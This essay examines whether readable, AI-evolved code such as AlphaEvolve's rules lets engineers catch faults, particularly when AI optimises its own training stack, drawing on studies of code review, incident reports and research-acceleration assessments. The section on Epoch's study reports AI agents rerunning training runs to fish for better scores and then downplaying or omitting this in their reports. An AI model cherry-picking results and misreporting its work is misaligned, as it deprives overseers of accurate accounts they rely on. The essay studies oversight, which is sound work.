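Google says that proposing circuit changes in Verilog fosters trust. That trust is warranted if engineers accept sound proposals and reject faulty ones. Kaufman and Murali's programmers had some warranted trust, because they accepted correct assertions more often than faulty ones. But they were just as confident when they were wrong, so their confidence was almost no help in judging whether they were right.

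If Google's designers accepted more of AlphaEvolve's circuits because the changes were in Verilog, that alone would not show that their trust was warranted, since they might also be accepting more bad circuits. Equivalence checking catches bad circuits, but no similar check catches a scheduling rule that wastes resources, so engineers could deploy a wasteful rule because they found it readable and trusted it.

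In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis explains that a reviewer can approve an AI-written change that has passed its tests without understanding it, and may sincerely believe they do understand it. A developer who changes unfamiliar code without AI has to understand it to make much progress. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday mechanisms such as sewing machines, and Spinellis suspects that the same is true of code.

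*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites experiments in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right. According to the same paper, making people work on the problem before they see the AI's answer reduces overreliance, though it takes more effort. Pricing the apartments first had a similar effect on Poursabzi-Sangdeh's participants.

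People's sense of their own understanding is somewhat informative, though. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, each extra point participants gave their understanding of a program on a five-point scale was associated with about 20% less time per fault. But they were rating code they had just produced themselves, which is probably easier to judge than a stranger's.

### How far this carries over to scheduler engineers

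None of these studies closely matches the situation of an engineer at Google with a seven-line formula, a simulator and a week to investigate. The apartment experiments used laypeople who had no way to run further tests, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results might differ for experts and other kinds of model. The code experiments used more skilled people, but gave them minutes per task and usually no tools. In Oertel and colleagues' study, each extra point of self-rated coding proficiency went with 37% less time per fault, so specialists should do better than the averages. For example, scheduling experts worked out much of what FunSearch's bin-packing rules do.

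The tendency to accept plausible code is more likely to carry over to Google's engineers. Kaufman and Murali found it in experienced programmers reading statements shorter than Google's rule. Because the rule outperformed its predecessor on live machines, an engineer at Google would also have good reason to believe it works, and might look less hard for cases where it fails.

A larger gap is that none of the code experiments included a neural policy. People missed many faults in readable code, but they might miss far more in a network. Only the apartment experiments compared a visible model with a hidden one, and their participants had to spot bad predictions, not diagnose or repair the model. The evidence therefore undermines the idea that readable code is enough to ensure that people catch errors, but it is very little help in judging whether engineers would do better with a network.

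### An experiment nobody has published

Researchers could test this directly by planting faults in an evolved rule and in an equally good neural policy. Making the faults comparable would be hard, because changing a sign in a short formula can reverse its behavior, while changing one weight in a network may do nothing. They could instead plant the fault in the rule and then train a network to imitate the faulty rule, so that both send the same jobs to the same wrong machines. Only the form of the policy would then differ, as in the apartment experiments.

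A network that copies a short formula might be unusually easy to investigate, so the experiment would also need a network that learned the task independently. Google has a suitable pair in its compiler, where Magellan's 143-line inlining rule performs about as well as the production network. The researchers could build realistic faults into both, such as an out-of-date input or training on the wrong measure of size.

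The participants should be engineers who maintain such systems. Each would work on both kinds of policy, in random order and with different faults in each. They would need the same simulator for both, and the tools a competent team would use for plotting and retraining the network.

Some of the systems should have no fault, because otherwise an engineer who suspects every system would seem good at finding errors. Some of the faults should lie outside the policy, perhaps in the code that reports free memory, since engineers with a real incident don't know in advance where to look.

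The researchers would record whether engineers noticed a problem, named the right cause and fixed it without worsening performance on unseen workloads. They would also record how long the engineers took and how confident they were in each answer, to see whether that confidence was warranted. Before looking for faults, the engineers could predict a few of the system's decisions under a time limit, the kind of measure that worked best for Arvan and colleagues.

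The experiment does not need to be large. If engineers diagnosed 80% of faults in the code and 60% in the network, about 80 diagnoses per system would usually be enough to detect the difference. Thirty engineers diagnosing four faults in each system would supply 120 per system, which leaves some margin because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Google's claim about debugging would gain strong support if engineers repaired more faults in readable code than in a system they couldn't read, without raising more false alarms. If they did equally well with both once they had the simulator, the simulator would explain their success. The result could easily differ by stage. For example, engineers may notice faults no sooner in readable code but repair them much faster.

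## What readable code secures when AI improves its own training stack

A fault in a training system can affect a model even after the code is fixed, because the model has already learned from what the system computed. Through AlphaEvolve, Gemini models have already proposed a tile-size heuristic that speeds up Gemini's training. Novikov and colleagues call this "a novel instance" of Gemini optimizing its own training process.

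### The size of one turn of the loop

The heuristic made one kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Those two figures give the share of training time, $f$, that the kernel took up beforehand. Its value depends on whether "23% faster" means that the kernel needs 23% less time or that it does 23% more work per second, which cuts its time by 18.7%.

$$f = \frac{0.01}{0.23} \approx 4.3\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad f = \frac{0.01}{1 - 1/1.23} \approx 5.3\%$$

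Google probably rounded the 1%. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could have been anywhere from 2% to 8%.

This share limits how much AlphaEvolve can shorten training by speeding up the kernel. On the central estimates, a kernel that took no time would have shortened training by only about 5%. A second 23% improvement would save about 0.8% of the original training time, because less kernel time would be left to cut. To keep shortening training, AlphaEvolve has to speed up other parts of the system.

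A 1% saving on a 90-day training run is about 22 hours. Such a saving leads to further savings only if it makes them easier to find. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve performs better with a stronger language model, so a better Gemini should help it find better heuristics. But Google could use the saved time to train Gemini only about 1% longer, which would hardly improve it. Halving the training time would take 69 separate savings of 1%.

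Cutting engineering time from months or weeks to days may do more to speed up the loop, because engineers can then get a new heuristic whenever the chip or the matrix shapes change.

Far larger speedups are possible on other code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude must make a small model's training code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speedup. The starting code must have been very inefficient to allow a 52-fold gain, whereas Google's experts had already tuned the Gemini kernel. The test is therefore good evidence that AI can optimize training code, but it is a poor guide to how much faster a production system could still become.

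### Changes to speed, numbers and learning

A faulty tile size and a faulty reward could each come from a one-line mistake but have very different consequences, so it helps to sort changes by what they can affect.

| What the change alters | Examples | How engineers can test it | How they can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Placing jobs on machines, choosing tile sizes | Time it | Reinstall the old rule |
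| Numerical results | Adding numbers in another order, storing fewer digits, using an approximation | Compare its output with a more precise calculation | Reinstall the old code, and retrain any model that the error affected |
| What the model learns | The optimizer, the training data, the reward | Train models with and without it | Return to an earlier copy of the model and train again |

The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of data.

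Tiling belongs mainly in the first row, but it can also affect the numbers. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a sum:

$$c = a_1b_1 + a_2b_2 + \dots + a_Kb_K$$

The kernel multiplies tiles of size $M \times N$ and $N \times P$. $M$ and $P$ determine which entries the chip computes together, and $N$ determines how many terms of each sum fall into one block. The grouping makes no difference in exact arithmetic, because addition gives the same total in any order.

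But a chip keeps only a limited number of digits. Suppose it keeps three, and the terms are 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them one at a time, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the last 0.4 gives 100 again. If the two small terms are in the same block, it adds them first to get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller.

Tiling preserves the mathematical operation but doesn't guarantee identical numerical results, although some kernels add terms in the same order whatever the tile size. Google has not reported whether the new heuristic changed any results.

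Differences of this size are normally harmless, but they can grow over many training steps, so two runs that differ only in tile size may end with different weights. Engineers therefore can't confirm that a new heuristic is harmless by checking that the final models are identical, but they can test the kernel separately on small whole numbers. If every product and partial sum is small enough for the chip to store exactly, the order of addition doesn't matter, and any difference in the outputs indicates a real fault.

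A change that saves time by altering how the chip stores numbers needs more care. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to speed up a method of computing on encrypted data. AlphaEvolve's most valuable edit removed a step that converted some inputs to 8-bit integers. The inputs ranged from 0 to 255, and bf16, the number format already in use, could represent all of them. Removing the conversion cut the operation's running time from 6.29 to 3.35 milliseconds.

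That edit is easy to read, but its safety depends on which inputs other code allows. Bf16 stores every whole number up to 256 exactly but skips some above that. If a later change allowed inputs up to 511, the chip would round 257 to 256, and the calculation could silently go wrong. A reviewer who looked only at the deleted line would not know which inputs the code had to handle.

Readers also can't easily tell from a company's summary whether an edit changed only training speed or what the model learned as well. According to Novikov and colleagues, the AlphaEvolve project that doubled Klarna's training speed also improved the model's quality. A speedup alone would not improve quality. Klarna may have used the extra speed to train for longer, or the edits may have changed what the model learned.

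### A compiler bug that changed Claude's answers

In August and September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse. Anthropic published an analysis tracing the complaints to three overlapping infrastructure bugs (summarized in InfoQ, 2025). One bug sent requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another, a wrong setting on TPU servers, corrupted some output.

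The third bug was a latent one in XLA, the compiler whose intermediate code AlphaEvolve edited in Google's attention experiment. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and a step called top-k picks the $k$ most likely. Anthropic used an approximate version of this step, which XLA translated incorrectly for TPUs. The bug affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

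Reading the source code for the top-k step would not have exposed the bug, because the compiler introduced the error afterwards. Anthropic said that complaints about output quality did not point to a single cause, because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates. According to its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic discovered after it began investigating that one of the bugs had also affected Claude Opus 3.

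These bugs affected finished models as they answered users, so Anthropic could fix the software without changing the models' weights. A similar bug during training would be harder to undo, because the weights would already have adjusted to the faulty calculations. Suppose a bug enters a 90-day run on day 30 and engineers find it on day 80. They might delete the faulty line in a minute, but to be certain of removing its influence, they would have to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before day 30 and repeat 50 days of training.

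### Training code that people can read and weights that they can't

Code that trains a model describes how the weights change at each step. For example, a common setting called weight decay shrinks every weight slightly. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.0001, each step multiplies each weight by $1 - 0.0000001$. Over a million steps, that would shrink a weight by about 10% if nothing else changed it. An engineer can work this out with a calculator, but can't predict which facts the finished model will remember or how it will respond to an unusual request. Those depend on how billions of weights change together in response to the training data.

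AlphaEvolve can edit this kind of code. Novikov and colleagues gave it a program that searches for faster matrix multiplication algorithms by adjusting numbers step by step, much as training adjusts weights. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve added weight decay to the optimizer, changed the starting values, and rewrote the loss function, which measures the error the search tries to reduce.

One of the new steps has another misleading comment. The step is labeled "Hallucination loss", with a note that it "encourages exploration by randomly replacing values". But the program combines the original values into a candidate answer before it replaces any of them, and it measures the main error on that candidate. The random values affect only two smaller penalties, one on numbers far from whole or half numbers and one on large numbers. A careful reader of the code can find this, but someone who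 relied on the comment would misunderstand what the search was doing.

The mistake did little harm here, because the search produced a multiplication algorithm that anyone can check by multiplying it out. If the same edits had changed how a language model was trained, engineers would have had no equivalent calculation to check the model's billions of new weights.

In their May 2026 update on Google's AlphaEvolve, Novikov and colleagues list neural network building blocks, synthetic data and safety mitigations for frontier models among its uses, all of which can affect what a model learns or how it behaves. They give no details of the edits or of how Google tested the resulting models.

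### More changes than people can review

Reviewing one seven-line rule is easy, but a training system could contain hundreds of evolved rules for kernels, caches, compilers and job placement. Ten rules form 45 pairs that might interact, and 100 rules form 4,950. For example, the best tile size depends partly on the compiler, so if AlphaEvolve improves the compiler, an existing tiling rule may become a bad one. An engineer who reread the rule would see no change in its code.

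Google hasn't published how many evolved rules it runs or how long engineers spend reviewing them, but Anthropic has released more about its own work. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but the work of reviewing still depends on the volume of code. If a day's merged code took an hour to read in 2024, eight times as much would take a full working day.

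Anthropic responded by automating much of its code review. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of AI agents that looks for bugs in almost every proposed change at the company. The share of changes with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. People still had to approve each change.

The agents found problems in 31% of changes under 50 lines, compared with 84% of those over 1,000 lines. A one-line edit that looked routine would have stopped a service from authenticating its users, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught it.

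Anthropic estimated that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The company's existing checks had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is a real improvement, but about two-thirds would still have reached users.

Human review has since become more selective. In Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* (2026), Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for the coding tool Claude Code, says people used to review everything and now review code where their expertise matters, such as security-sensitive code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of the tool's code and that the team says nobody keeps a complete picture of it in mind. One change went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Claude Code is a product, not a training system, so Anthropic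 may review its training code differently.

Reviewers outside AI companies are also under pressure. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analyzed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. By comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times, they found that coding agents raised productivity but also lengthened reviews and increased the share of changes that needed revision. As a result, firms' output rose by less than their coding productivity.

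A survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) supports this. It covered 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck for 45%, and 47% said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the bottleneck figure deserves some caution. The low confidence is more believable because it reflects poorly on AI-written code.

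### Faster research and evidence that outsiders can't read

Faster research would produce more changes. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's records and interviewing about 15 of its employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speedup to AI assistance. Growth in computing power does not explain the speedup.

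The estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. It also measures how fast models improve, so it can't be compared directly with the 1% that AlphaEvolve saved in training time. Even so, the gap suggests that AI speeds up research mostly through the ordinary work of writing code and running experiments, and only a little through optimized kernels.

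METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI research over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is roughly twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to the research. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had found it plausible that the mid-July models were already past the early-warning threshold, although METR agreed with Anthropic that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

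Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these estimates. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Companies have the same reason to keep efficient training code secret. Google has published its scheduling rule but not the tiling heuristic that speeds up Gemini's training. Readable code helps only the people allowed to see it, and for training systems those are mostly the developer's own employees.

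### Results that looked better than they were

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of whether AI agents could invent a training technique by themselves (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and no internet access. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

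Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training and excluded gains from outside the rules. Newer models, whose training data probably included SDPO, came closer to its gain but did not fully match it.

Both agents made their results look better by rerunning almost identical training runs and keeping good scores. If a method has no effect on average and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 10 runs will still be about 1.5 points above the average by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol omitted its reruns from its report.

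An engineer could read the code for such a technique and find no error, because the code does what the agent described. The error is in which runs the agent chose to report. To find it, a reviewer needs a record of every run, including the unreported ones. Readable transcripts of the agents' work, rather than readable code, let Epoch catch the problem.

Owen and Bye conclude that people would have to check all of an agent's research carefully, which reduces the value of handing the research over. They tested one technique and a handful of models, and they stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. Better agents may need less checking, but they may also produce misleading reports that are harder to recognize.

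### Reading, verifying and testing

Google's engineers make the case for reading AlphaEvolve's code both in their writing and in how they use the system. In the encryption project, a programmer reviewed the best program before merging it into the library. Readable code is valuable even if engineers don't remember every rule, because when something goes wrong they can look at the relevant change, see what it did and remove it. It also makes it easier to decide who should review a change. An engineer can quickly tell whether an edit affects a tile size or the reward, and spend more time on the reward.

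Fung accepts part of this argument, since her team still wants experts to read security-sensitive code. But she expects the balance between trust and verification to keep shifting as models improve, and her team's experience shows that engineers can run a product without anyone understanding all of it. In the earlier experiments on error detection, programmers accepted about half of the faulty statements they read, which adds to the doubt.

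Verification looks more promising where engineers can state exactly what the code should do, as they can for a circuit that must keep the same function. Computers can repeat a check whenever the code changes, so checking doesn't depend on how many reviewers are available.

Many parts of a training system are harder to verify. Gorantala and colleagues tested their evolved encryption code by encrypting random inputs, running the code, decrypting the results and comparing them with the right answers. They would like software to check that the new program is equivalent to the old one, which would reduce human review, but they call this "an unsolved research problem". Somebody also has to decide what to verify. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers increasingly have AI systems write the tests as well as the code. A model that misunderstands a function's purpose may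 write a test with the same misunderstanding, and the faulty code will pass.

Neither reading code nor proving it correct is enough to judge changes whose effects appear only in the trained model. Reading a new reward function shows what it rewards, and a proof can confirm that the code calculates the reward correctly. But a model might still learn to earn the reward in a way nobody wanted. Owen and Bye don't make this argument, but their results support it, because the agents' techniques could be judged only by training models and comparing the scores.

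Testing the model, as supporters of verification might propose, works when the effect is large, but small effects take many runs to detect. If a change shifts a score by half as much as the normal variation between runs, engineers need about 63 runs with the change and 63 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is feasible for a small model but not for one the size of Gemini. Engineers also can't assume that a result from a small model will hold for a large one. When Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one, the agents recovered 97% of the possible improvement, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

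Scores also cover only what people thought to measure. A new data mixture might raise every benchmark score while making the model slightly more likely to make up answers. If that model then powers AlphaEvolve, it will generate the next round of changes. A fault in a tiling rule mostly wastes time, but a fault in what Gemini learns could affect the edits it later suggests, even though those edits would still be readable code.

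Engineers can limit this risk before a search begins by choosing which blocks of code AlphaEvolve may change. A search that may change only the tiling heuristic can't touch the optimizer or the training data, no matter how many candidates it produces or whether anyone reads them. But such a search also can't save more than the few percent of training time that the kernel takes. The larger gains are in the optimizer, the data and the reward, where engineers can learn the least about the result from reading the code.
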